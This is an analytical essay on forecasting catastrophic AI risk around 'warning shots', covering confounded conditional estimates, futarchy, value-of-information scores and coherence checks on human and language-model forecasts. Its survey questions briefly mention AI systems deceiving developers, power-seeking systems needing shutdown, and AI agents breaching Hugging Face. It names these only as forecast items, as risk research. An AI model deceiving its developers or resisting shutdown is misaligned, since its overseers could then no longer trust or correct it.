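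A sensible forecaster asked for an estimate just after a real warning shot will already take the likely response into account. Asking again once people have responded therefore doesn't separate the evidence from the effect of the response. In the model, the forecaster would go from 15.5% to 18.0% straight after the event, because they expect a strong response with 60% probability. Their estimate would later fall to 12.9% if the response was strong or rise to 25.8% if it was weak. Weighted by probability, these later changes average to zero, so the second round measures only how much the response surprised the forecaster.

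Something like this happened during the 2023 study. GPT-4 had just come out when the project began, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates over the two months, three of them because of the policy response. One of the three had expected some response but underestimated how seriously relevant people would take the risk, and went from 25% to 20%. Another went from 21% to 18%, partly because they had largely left regulation out of their original model. Readers could not infer these different reasons from the estimates alone, and neither drop measures the full effect of the response.

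It would also help to ask forecasters, just after a warning shot, what their estimate would be if nobody changed their behaviour because of it. In the model the answer is 25.8%, and the drop from there to 18.0% is the effect the forecaster expects the response to have. People might find the question strange, particularly if governments have already started to act. Even so, adding it is probably the easiest improvement to the 2023 format, and an interviewer could ask it before any warning shot had happened.

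The response to a warning shot can also be evidence about the risk. If a government suddenly orders every AI company to stop training, it may know something that the public does not. The order could then make a forecaster more worried, even though it makes everyone safer.

### Conditional prediction markets

People can also bet on conditional probabilities in prediction markets. A contract might pay $1 if an outcome happens, and traders get all their money back if the condition is not met. A price of 18 cents then suggests a conditional probability of 18%. Nobody could collect winnings on human extinction, so a market on AI risk would need a smaller disaster as its outcome, but it would have the same confounding problem.

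In 2022 a market that used internet points put the chance of someone launching a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and, by implication, 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought traders probably expected a no-fly zone to cause escalation. But the prices would also make sense if the declaration had no effect and merely showed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks. The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives a simpler case, in which the choice between two presidential candidates has no effect on the chance of a nuclear attack, but that chance is 1/3 in the futures where one candidate wins and 1/4 where the other does.

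This matters if people use market prices to make decisions, but not if they only want to know how worried to be after a warning shot. In that case they want a conditional probability, which a good market would provide. Hanson proposed using prices to make decisions under the name "futarchy". A community would bet on how well things would go under each policy and adopt the one with the better price.

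Suppose that after a warning shot, a government sets up prediction markets on whether to adopt emergency rules. Investigators are about to give officials a secret report, which is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. Without the rules, the chance of a disaster is 30% if the report is alarming and 10% if it is reassuring. The rules would cut each risk by a fifth, to 24% and 8%. Officials have an 80% chance of adopting them after an alarming report and a 20% chance after a reassuring one.

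The market price would be 20.8% with the rules (0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 8%) and 14% without them (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%). A government that followed these prices would reject rules that reduce the average risk from 20% to 16%.

Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, accepts that this can happen but considers it rare. The bias arises only if the decision depends on information that the prices do not reflect. He suggests letting the market make the decision directly or letting officials trade on what they know, and making the moment of decision clear. In the example, the government could publish the report while the market was still open. If the report was alarming, the prices would move to 24% with the rules and 30% without them, which is the right comparison.

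Dynomight doubts that putting the market in charge is enough, and uses two coins to show why. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). The coin with the higher price gets flipped, its contracts pay $1 for heads, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets their money back. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other traders find out that coin B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay. If they find out that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

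Bolton Bailey then ran a market like this with real traders, and revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed. As Dynomight had predicted, people had bid coin B far above coin A. But the prices reflected the true odds by the close. Dynomight replied with a version in which the market could close at random on any day, so that the distortion would last until the end.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the prices in both versions were badly biased. In each, traders set a price, and new information may then come out before the decision. He thinks real organisations can avoid this sequence by holding a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options.

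Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts cannot solve the problem in general. If traders get their money back whenever the price ends up below some threshold, their returns don't depend on what would have happened in those cases, so two people who disagree only about those cases will pay the same price. Similarly, the two forecasters with opposite views of a warning shot would agree on prices because no contract pays out on what a warning shot would have done in a future without one.

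Hanson's remedies are reasonable for emergency rules, but most of them don't apply to warning shots. Nobody decides whether a genuine warning shot will happen, so there is no official who could trade on inside information and no decision to announce. Whether one happens depends partly on how hard alignment is, which traders don't know. Hidden information of this kind biases the prices, and nobody can publish it while the market is open.

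Randomisation is the most reliable remedy. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* suggests cancelling 99.9% of markets and making the decision at random in the other 0.1%. (EDT, or evidential decision theory, favours whichever option would be the best news.) Because bets would count only when the decision was random, traders would have to predict what each option causes. Commenters doubted that people would tie up money in markets that almost never pay out. The post proposes offering traders a subsidy 1,000 times as large, which should cost little more on average because it is needed only one time in 1,000.

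But another commenter pointed out that the method works only for decisions by people who agree to it. Someone worried that Apple might sue them can't make Apple decide by coin toss, and nobody could responsibly toss a coin to decide whether an AI disaster should happen. A regulator could, however, draw lots after a warning shot to decide which AI companies get extra inspections. That would help show whether inspections work, which a forecaster needs to know to estimate the effect of the response.

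## How much forecasting questions about AI incidents reveal

Someone who only wants to know which AI incidents to watch for has less need to separate what a warning shot reveals about the risk from what it causes. They need questions whose answers would change how likely they think catastrophe is, for whatever reason. A question is of little use to them if the incident almost certainly won't happen, or if it would hardly change their estimate.

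### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) takes both problems into account. McCaslin and colleagues calculate it using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If an estimate moves from q to p, the divergence is:

KL(p‖q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is zero if the estimate does not move, and it grows as p gets further from q. The VOI of a question C, or crux, is the average divergence over its two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

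VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not-C) × KL(P(U|not-C)‖P(U))

Raw VOI is hard to interpret, and it is always low for people who are nearly certain about U, since they have little left to learn. The researchers therefore divide it by the VOI of a perfect question, whose answer would settle whether U happens:

Maximum VOI = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

The result is the "percentage of maximum", which is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about U that they expect the answer to remove.

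The forecaster from the first example puts extinction at 21%, gives a warning shot a 40% chance, and would revise the extinction estimate to 15% if one happened and 25% if it did not. The divergences are 0.0118 and 0.0046, so the VOI is 0.4 × 0.0118 + 0.6 × 0.0046, or about 0.0075. The question of whether a warning shot occurs therefore scores only 1.5% of the maximum of 0.514, even though a warning shot would cut this forecaster's estimate by more than a quarter.

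The other forecaster in that example would move from 21% to 30% after a warning shot and to 15% without one, which gives a VOI score of 3.1%. The two scores don't show that a warning shot would reassure one forecaster and alarm the other. VOI is useful for choosing questions, but it can't be used to determine which way an estimate should move.

### Value of discrimination

A related measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), is the amount by which two people should expect a question to reduce their disagreement. If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is what each would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right:

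D = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

VOD is two people's current disagreement minus the average of their disagreements after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely each answer is. The two people may also disagree about how likely a yes is, so the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds.

Suppose a worried forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The worried forecaster thinks a certain incident is 80% likely, and would move to 24% if it happened and 4% if it did not. The sceptic thinks the incident is 20% likely, and would move to 4.2% if it happened and 0.2% if it did not. Their odds on the incident are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the compromise probability is 50%. Their disagreement about extinction is 0.61 now, and would be 0.39 after the incident and 0.12 without it. The average of those two outcomes is 0.25, so learning whether the incident happens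 should remove almost 60% of their disagreement. The question works well because they expect different answers and each would move towards the other's estimate if wrong about the incident.

VOD can also be negative. The two forecasters who both start at 21% have no disagreement to remove, and they will disagree whatever happens.

### How the researchers built the trees

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviewing experts could produce questions with a high value of information (VOI). Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on short-range questions.

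Each interview lasted about an hour and produced a "conditional tree", a diagram of events that would make extinction more or less likely. The interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, which the study defined as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000. They brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would greatly raise their estimate. They picked the best one and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for a later date, such as 2050, taking the first event as given.

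For example, someone who starts at 10% might move to 15% if an AI system deceives its developers by 2030, and to 30% if developers then have to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050. A complete tree would also need estimates for futures in which one or both events do not happen.

The researchers offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the best questions, but people still tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events. The interviewers did not ask how likely each event was, which they later regretted because the value of information depends on it. They also did not ask whether an event would make extinction more likely or would only be evidence that it already was, so the trees cannot separate these two cases.

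Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions from the interviews, and the researchers used their answers to help choose a shorter list. The experts had less time, so five colleagues who knew their views well ranked questions on their behalf. For the questions with a 2030 deadline, the colleagues' rankings were roughly the reverse of the experts' own later answers. The researchers had picked one question, about AI buying goods by itself, at random from the bottom half of the list, and it came second in the experts' answers. The experts may never have seen some of the 2030 questions they would have found most informative.

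In the main survey, the same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts each answered three or six randomly chosen questions, so each question got only four to six expert answers.

### What the incident questions showed

On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table gives their answers on four incidents: AI systems preventing many people from using their money, voting or moving freely (CX30), deception by a leading company's system (ZD30), an attempt to shut down a power-seeking system (ZA50), and a million deaths followed by an ineffectual response (CX50). Relative risk is the factor by which respondents would multiply their estimate of extinction if the incident happened.

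| Question | Group | Chance of incident | Relative risk | Percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CX30 | Superforecasters | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% |
| CX30 | Experts | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| ZD30 | Superforecasters | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% |
| ZD30 | Experts | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| ZA50 | Superforecasters | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
| ZA50 | Experts | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
| CX50 | Superforecasters | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% |

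The figures are group averages, and no single person could consistently hold some of these combinations. The experts did not answer CX50.

On average, both groups would raise their estimates after each of these incidents. This fits the view that warning shots are bad news, though a relative risk of 1.1 is close to no change. The superforecasters would not necessarily end up more worried than the experts, despite their larger multipliers. An estimate of 0.1% can be multiplied by 100 and reach only 10%, while an estimate of 17% cannot be multiplied by six without exceeding 100%.

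One person accounts for most of the superforecasters' result on CX30. This respondent gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, a relative risk of 100. They therefore placed half of the total extinction risk in futures where the event happened by 2030 (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and for them the question scored 25% of the maximum. The other seven thought the event was 18% likely on average, and their average relative risk was about 1. Three of them would not have changed their estimates, and one would have lowered theirs. The average relative risk for all eight is (100 + 7 × 1) / 8, or about 13.4. Without the outlier it would be about 1, and the question's average score would fall from 3.55% to roughly 0.5%.

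McCaslin and colleagues kept the outlier because an unusual opinion in a small sample may be common in a larger population. That is a fair reason to keep it, but one person in eight is weak evidence of how common the opinion is. A reader who saw only the 13.4 could easily think that superforecasters in general would be alarmed by the event, when most of this group would not.

CX50's high score also depends on one strong opinion. ZA50's score is more robust among the superforecasters. When the researchers simulated other samples by redrawing from the answers, ZA50 scored higher than the other questions with later deadlines 87% of the time, compared with 67% for CX50. On average, the experts would multiply their estimate by 0.6 if no shutdown attempt of the kind ZA50 describes happened by 2050, so a non-event can also be informative.

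The experts expected to learn much more from questions with later deadlines. Those due after 2030 scored 5.9% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.043) and did not depend on any one question or respondent. Their highest-scoring question, at 14.7%, was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. The low scores for the 2030 questions are discouraging for anyone who hopes an incident in the next few years will settle the argument about AI risk, although poor screening of those questions may be partly responsible.

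### Sixteen scenarios

Knowing how a forecaster would react to each of two incidents is not enough to predict how they would react to both, because the second might add little if it reveals the same problem as the first. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters therefore estimated the risk for all 16 combinations of answers to four binary questions: CX30, ZA50, CX50, and whether experts would think by 2030 that pathogens capable of causing extinction would soon be cheap to make. They also gave each of these scenarios a probability, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%.

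The combined estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.94%. It would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did. If the dangerous pathogens and the million deaths both happened, regardless of the other two events, it would rise to 6.21%. The group gave this combination a 2.82% chance.

All four events together have a relative risk of 10.7, lower than the 13.4 for CX30 alone in the main survey, probably mainly because the averages were calculated differently. In the main survey, the researchers calculated a multiplier for each person and then averaged the multipliers, so one person's hundredfold increase had a large effect. For the scenarios, they averaged the estimates first, which gives little weight to someone who starts at 0.1%.

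Two of the superforecasters had also changed their overall estimates since the main survey in July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have caused the changes. Both estimates roughly quadrupled without any of the four incidents happening, a larger change than the average superforecaster had predicted if an AI system deceived its developers.

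### How much weight the study can bear

The study cannot show which incident is most informative. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between any two questions in either group. The superforecasters' answers also changed a lot between the one-minute and 20-minute rounds. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, scored zero with every respondent in the quick round, then came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between the two rounds was only 0.37 for the chance of an event and 0.2 for the chance of extinction if it happened.

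The differences between the two groups are just as hard to interpret. The experts were worried about AI and worked on it or in related fields, while the superforecasters were sceptics with more practice at forecasting. They had also just spent weeks debating AI risk with people who disagreed with them. If the superforecasters react more strongly to visible harm, the reason may be their scepticism or their forecasting practice. The survey included no worried superforecasters or sceptical AI experts, who would have helped to separate these explanations.

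McCaslin and colleagues' clearest positive result came from comparing their interview questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Two of the popular questions, on AI films and on chess, scored 0.00%. The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because the same superforecasters helped choose which interview questions reached the main survey. Still, people usually choose questions on these sites out of interest, so deliberately searching for informative ones ought to work better.

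### Incident questions on forecasting sites

Both sites now host versions of CX30, ZA50 and CX50. Traders on Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* put the chance of CX30 at 34% in both March and December 2025. This is close to the experts' 37% and about twice the superforecasters' 16%. However, they had traded only 65 units of play money, so the agreement with the experts means little. One commenter thought the title suggested an AI taking over a national government by blackmail or force, and that the criteria were far from what most people would understand by it.

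Manifold's title for CX50 makes it a question about whether the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills more than a million people. In the study, CX50 requires both the deaths and the insufficient response, so a forecaster could give it a 6% chance while thinking that an insufficient response would be very likely after such a disaster. Manifold's version is arguably more useful because it is directly about the response, but answers to it are not comparable with the superforecasters' 6%.

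A busier market, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths alone would meet the threshold. In July 2025 its prices implied a 34% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026, 55% by the end of 2029 and 71% by the end of 2030. If no incident had happened in earlier years, they implied a 4% chance of one in 2029 and a 36% chance in 2030, and it is hard to think of a reason why 2029 should be so safe.

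### The 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts.

The tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction, but a follow-up survey did. According to the researcher Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, the superforecasters who answered the survey had given a median of 0.225% in the tournament and gave 1% assuming AGI would arrive by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The follow-up asked about human extinction without specifying the cause, so part of the increase may reflect dangers other than AI.

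These answers concern AI's capabilities rather than its failures, and AGI could arrive by 2070 with or without a warning shot. But the experts' threefold increase is larger than any average increase in the incident table for experts in the later study. This fits the later group's general preference for questions about capabilities and alignment.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35%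 among the public. Panelists most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

If such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters thought there was a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Combined with the overall figures, this suggests a chance of about 16% to 18% by then. Manifold's 71% by the end of 2030 is around four times as high. Its market requires twice as many deaths as the panel's question, but $1 billion of damage, a hundredth of the panel's threshold, is also enough. The lower damage threshold may explain part of the gap, and the panelists may also have had a stricter idea of what it means for AI to cause an event. The gap is still too large for a forecaster to treat either figure as a reliable base rate.

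The published results include estimates of catastrophe conditional on the speed of AI progress, but not on whether one of these smaller events occurs. The median expert put the chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within a five-year period at 2% if progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. Some panelists wrote that they expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a disaster became that large, so they were allowing for the effect of a warning shot without quantifying it.

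Weighting the 2% and 10% by the panel's forecasts of how fast AI will progress could give a wrong overall estimate, as a correction to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) shows. The Institute first reported that experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. But the survey had asked what share of panelists would later say the rapid scenario was the best match, and the average answer was 23%. Someone could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

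The panel's experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this did not count because the company had already released the models.

### Conditioning on the response

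Another survey comes closer to estimating how much a good response would help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports estimates that 272 experts made in late 2025 for the next five years, both under business as usual and with practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and the ability to develop weapons, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 21.5% under business as usual, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), and at 12% with mitigation, according to MIT Sloan.

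That is a reduction of about 44%. In the earlier example of a warning shot that is twice as likely if alignment is hard, the response would have to cut the risk by 46% to offset the evidence that alignment is hard. The experts' mitigation would therefore fall just short, even if a warning shot were certain to lead to it. The comparison is loose, because the survey counted $100 billion of financial losses as catastrophic, and measures that prevent such losses might do less to prevent extinction.

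### When the forecasts can be checked

The deadline for CX30 and ZD30 is 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants then for new estimates of extinction risk, to see whether they change their minds as they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a similar plan for the 2022 tournament, whose 2030 questions should show whether people who are good at forecasting five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risks.

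The researchers could start sooner by asking the superforecasters and experts who answered ZD30 and ZA50 whether they think the Hugging Face breach met the conditions, and what they now think the risk of extinction is. They could then compare the answers with the changes the forecasters predicted in 2023. Some would probably say that the breach did not count. If their estimates had changed anyway, that would suggest that the questions left out something the forecasters cared about.

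## Keeping conditional and unconditional estimates consistent

Forecasters' later estimates can be compared with the changes they predicted in 2023 only if their 2023 answers were consistent. Forecasters who give the chance of a warning shot, the chance of catastrophe after one and the overall chance of catastrophe also determine the chance of catastrophe without a warning shot, even if they have never thought about it. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the forecasters they surveyed often struggled at first to give conditional answers that were logically possible.

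### What the arithmetic rules out

The overall estimate is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so the fourth number follows from the other three:

P(U|not-W) = (P(U) − P(W) × P(U|W)) / P(not-W)

The result has to be between 0 and 1, which limits the overall estimate from both sides:

P(W) × P(U|W) ≤ P(U) ≤ P(W) × P(U|W) + P(not-W)

The lower limit holds because a catastrophe that follows a warning shot is still a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than catastrophe in general. Giving two events together a higher probability than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

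Dividing the lower limit by P(U) gives a rule for relative risk, P(U|W) / P(U):

P(W) × P(U|W) / P(U) ≤ 1

If a warning shot happens, a forecaster can multiply their estimate of catastrophe by at most 1/P(W), where P(W) is the probability they had given to a warning shot. For a forecaster who gave it a 40% chance, the limit is 2.5. The limit exists because P(W) times the multiplier is the share of catastrophes that a warning shot would precede, which cannot be more than 100%.

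The changes a forecaster expects must also cancel out on average:

P(W) × (P(U|W) − P(U)) + P(not-W) × (P(U|not-W) − P(U)) = 0

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried participant who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 25% and thinks an event is 20% likely. The participant's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. This person will probably end up more worried, but the 20% chance of a fall of 18.8 percentage points exactly offsets the 80% chance of a rise of 4.7. Nobody can expect to become more worried whether or not the event happens without being inconsistent. If a warning shot would alarm a forecaster, and a quiet period would alarm them equally because companies might grow complacent, their estimate should already be higher.

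These rules apply to conditional estimates, not interventional ones. In the earlier worked model, weighting the interventional estimates of 13.0% and 18.5% by the chance of each case gives 16.3%, but the overall risk is 15.5%. A forecaster who gave these answers would seem to have made a mistake, but may instead have read "if a warning shot happens" as "if someone causes one".

### The check in the conditional trees survey

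The survey by McCaslin and colleagues tested each set of answers against the lower limit. If P(U) was not greater than P(U|C) × P(C), the software prompted the respondent to revise. It did so only once per question, but the researchers contacted anyone whose answers were still inconsistent at the end. The earlier interviews had no such software, and the researchers left three of one interviewee's answers out of their average because the probabilities were impossible.

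Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 21%, a warning shot at 50%, and extinction after a warning shot at 45%. The product of the last two is 22.5%, which is more than 21%, so the software would flag the answers as inconsistent. If the forecaster then lowered the 45% to 41%, the product would be 20.5% and the answers would pass. But that leaves only half a percentage point of risk for futures without a warning shot, which implies a 1% chance of extinction in those futures. Someone who thinks a capable AI could kill everyone without any earlier failure would probably reject that 1% if they saw it, but the software doesn't prompt them to review it.

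The check also misses answers that break the upper limit. A forecaster might put extinction at 30%, a warning shot at 90%, and extinction after a warning shot at 15%. The product of the last two is 13.5%, which is below 30%, so the answers pass. But the chance of extinction if no warning shot occurred would have to be 165%. This mistake is hard to make when the overall estimate is 0.25%. It is easier to make for a worried expert who thinks a warning shot is very likely and would lower their extinction estimate if one occurred.

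Showing people the implied fourth number would catch both problems. Another option is to ask for it separately. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) distinguishes rules that apply because some probabilities determine others from rules that follow from the limits of 0 and 1 on any probability. Only the second type applies to three answers, so a wide range of answers will pass. Asking for the fourth exposes even small inconsistencies, because the overall estimate must exactly equal the weighted average of the conditional estimates.

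Hess and Levine also suggest that people who learn their beliefs are inconsistent could move to the closest consistent set. This is convenient, but that set may not be the one the person would choose. The forecaster with the 22.5% product could raise the overall estimate, decide that a warning shot is less likely, or decide that it would be less alarming. These are different opinions about AI, so it is better to ask the forecaster which one they hold.

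### How averaging breaks consistency

A group's average answers can imply a probability above 100% even if every member's answers are consistent. On average, the superforecasters gave CX30, the question about AI shutting many people out of their money or elections, a 16% chance and a relative risk of 13.4. Multiplying these implies that, if extinction occurs, there is a 214% chance the event came first. For CX50, a million deaths followed by an ineffectual response, the averages were 6% and 23.2, which imply a 139% chance.

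The CX30 figure is so high because of the one outlier, whose own answers are consistent (0.5% times 100 is 0.5). Averaging the two columns separately combines that person's multiplier with the higher probabilities that other people gave. This will often happen, because only people who think an event is unlikely can give a very large multiplier without contradicting themselves.

The CX50 figures are also different kinds of average. The 23.2 is an ordinary mean, but the table of questions due after 2030 gives the 6% as a geometric mean of odds, which puts more weight on very low answers. An ordinary mean would probably be higher than 6%, which would push the product further outside the possible range.

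The experts' figures for CX30 pass the test, since 37% times 1.9 is about 70%. But the two figures come from different sets of experts, because not all of them answered the same questions. McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the average estimate of all 11 experts by the average relative risk from the five who answered the question about CX30.

Medians avoid the influence of one extreme answer but can also be inconsistent. Here are three forecasters whose own answers all add up:

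| Forecaster | Chance of a warning shot | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if not | Extinction overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Second | 10% | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| Third | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Median | 50% | 30% | 30% | 15% |

Judging by the medians, this group's estimate would double whatever happened. No member of the group believes anything of the kind.

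The 2023 study has a similar result. In the ten-minute version of the question about escalating disasters, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they did not. The group's overall median at the end of the project was 20%, below both. Part of the gap may come from timing, because the overall median had been 25% at the start. These medians do not show that the participants contradicted themselves.

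### Averaging whole tables

To keep the averaged estimates consistent, the researcher first combines each person's answers into a table showing the probability of each combination of warning shot and extinction. Three consistent answers are enough to fill in the table. The researcher then averages the tables cell by cell and calculates the conditional estimates from the averaged table.

For example, one forecaster gives a warning shot a 1% chance, and puts extinction at 1% overall and 50% after a warning shot. Another gives a warning shot a 50% chance and puts extinction at 10% whether or not it happens. Out of 1,000 futures, they expect:

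| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot, extinction | 5 | 50 | 27.5 |
| Warning shot, no extinction | 5 | 450 | 227.5 |
| No warning shot, extinction | 5 | 50 | 27.5 |
| No warning shot, no extinction | 985 | 450 | 717.5 |

Averaging their answers separately would give a 25.5% chance of a warning shot and a relative risk of 25.5. The product of these is 6.5, which is impossible because it can't exceed 1. In the averaged table, 255 of 1,000 futures have a warning shot, and 27.5 of those end in extinction. The estimate of extinction is therefore 10.8% with a warning shot, 3.7% without one, and 5.5% overall. The relative risk is 10.8% divided by 5.5%, or about 2, and its product with the 25.5% chance of a warning shot is about 0.5, which is possible.

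The 10.8% is much closer to the second forecaster's 10% than to the first forecaster's 50%. This is reasonable, since the second forecaster thought a warning shot was 50 times as likely, and seeing one would be a good reason to trust that person's view more. But the first forecaster's higher estimate barely affects the result, so researchers who use this method should also publish the individual estimates.

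The method only works if each person's estimates are consistent. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* gives the example of a judge who puts 60% on two things both being true but 0% on one of them. Averaging this judge's answers with other people's leaves the group's estimates inconsistent too, so the survey's check was useful, though incomplete.

### From 0.25% to 0.94%

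The superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94% in the survey of 16 scenarios, but only two of the seven people who took the second survey had raised their estimates. The increase therefore does not show that the group as a whole had become more worried.

The two changes do not seem to explain the whole difference between the two surveys' averages. Eight people averaging 0.25% have estimates totaling 2 percentage points, and the two increases (from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%) add 3.5, for a total of 5.5. Even if the person who did not take part in the second survey had given 0% in the first, the remaining seven would average only about 0.8%.

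The rest probably comes from how the researchers combined the answers. They averaged the probability of each scenario and the chance of extinction in that scenario separately, then multiplied the two averages. The result is a single, consistent set of probabilities, but it need not match the group's average estimate of extinction. The same method gives an overall estimate of 11.6% for the two forecasters above, although they put extinction at 1% and 10%. The researchers published the survey data, so anyone could multiply each person's figures before averaging and see how much of the 0.94% remains.

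McCaslin and colleagues offer two explanations for the changes: recent events and the exercise itself. Recent events seem the weaker explanation, since the other five respondents lived through the same months without changing their estimates. The exercise could easily have had an effect, because it showed respondents the overall estimate that their scenarios implied. If someone gives a 10% chance of extinction to scenarios with a combined probability of 40%, those scenarios alone imply a 4% chance of extinction. A person who had previously said 1% would have to lower those figures or accept the higher total. But the other five did the same exercise, and two people are too few to show which explanation is right.

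### Which estimate should one trust?

If the exercise did cause the change, the two superforecasters' direct estimates had conflicted with their views of the separate scenarios. Research on AI forecasters gives some reason to doubt that the more detailed estimate is better. An advantage of studying language models is that researchers can ask each question in a separate conversation, where the model has no access to its earlier answers.

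In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven leading models short sets of records, such as how often a news source had been right in the past. Each model estimated the probability of an event directly, then estimated the probability of a hidden factor, such as whether the source was careful, and the probability of the event in each case. The hidden factor has the same role as alignment difficulty in the earlier examples. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate differed by less than 2 percentage points on average from the average of the model's conditional estimates, weighted by the probability it gave each case. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the gap was equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%.

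Within every model, larger gaps between the direct estimate and the weighted average went with larger errors. This is partly automatic, because when two estimates of the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash usually did better with the weighted average, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had smaller errors on average when they answered directly. A conflict between the two estimates is therefore a reason to reconsider both. Potash also found that the models almost always passed simple tests, such as whether their probabilities added up to 1, so passing such a test is weak evidence that someone's estimates are consistent. Potash tested only probabilities between 10% and 90%, and people or models may be less consistent about a risk of 0.1%.

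*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and colleagues, includes a test that would also suit human forecasters. The forecaster gives the probability of one event, the probability of a second event given the first, and the probability of both. The third answer should be the product of the other two. Researchers running a survey on warning shots could ask directly how likely it is that a warning shot and extinction will both happen, instead of calculating it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that Paleka and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reason at length, and that more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate.

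Another way to measure a forecaster's inconsistency is to calculate how much someone could be certain to win by betting against them. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) give the example of a forecaster who puts 60% on one outcome and 50% on the only alternative, and so should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets certain to return $1. They found that language models generally break Bayes' rule when they update on new evidence, but do much better if they can reason and run code.

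In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this kind of guaranteed profit to compare the consistency of 15 models' forecasts of stock returns. The profit ranged from about 0.2% to 20% of the stake, and the more consistent models were generally more accurate. In further tests on one model, questions that linked two stocks or two days made its answers less consistent. Asking all 14 questions about a stock's next-day return in one prompt almost eliminated the inconsistency. Averaging five repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time.

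This suggests putting all four questions about a warning shot on one page, though people may not respond as that model did. They might also adjust their estimates until they are consistent, without thinking harder about any of them.

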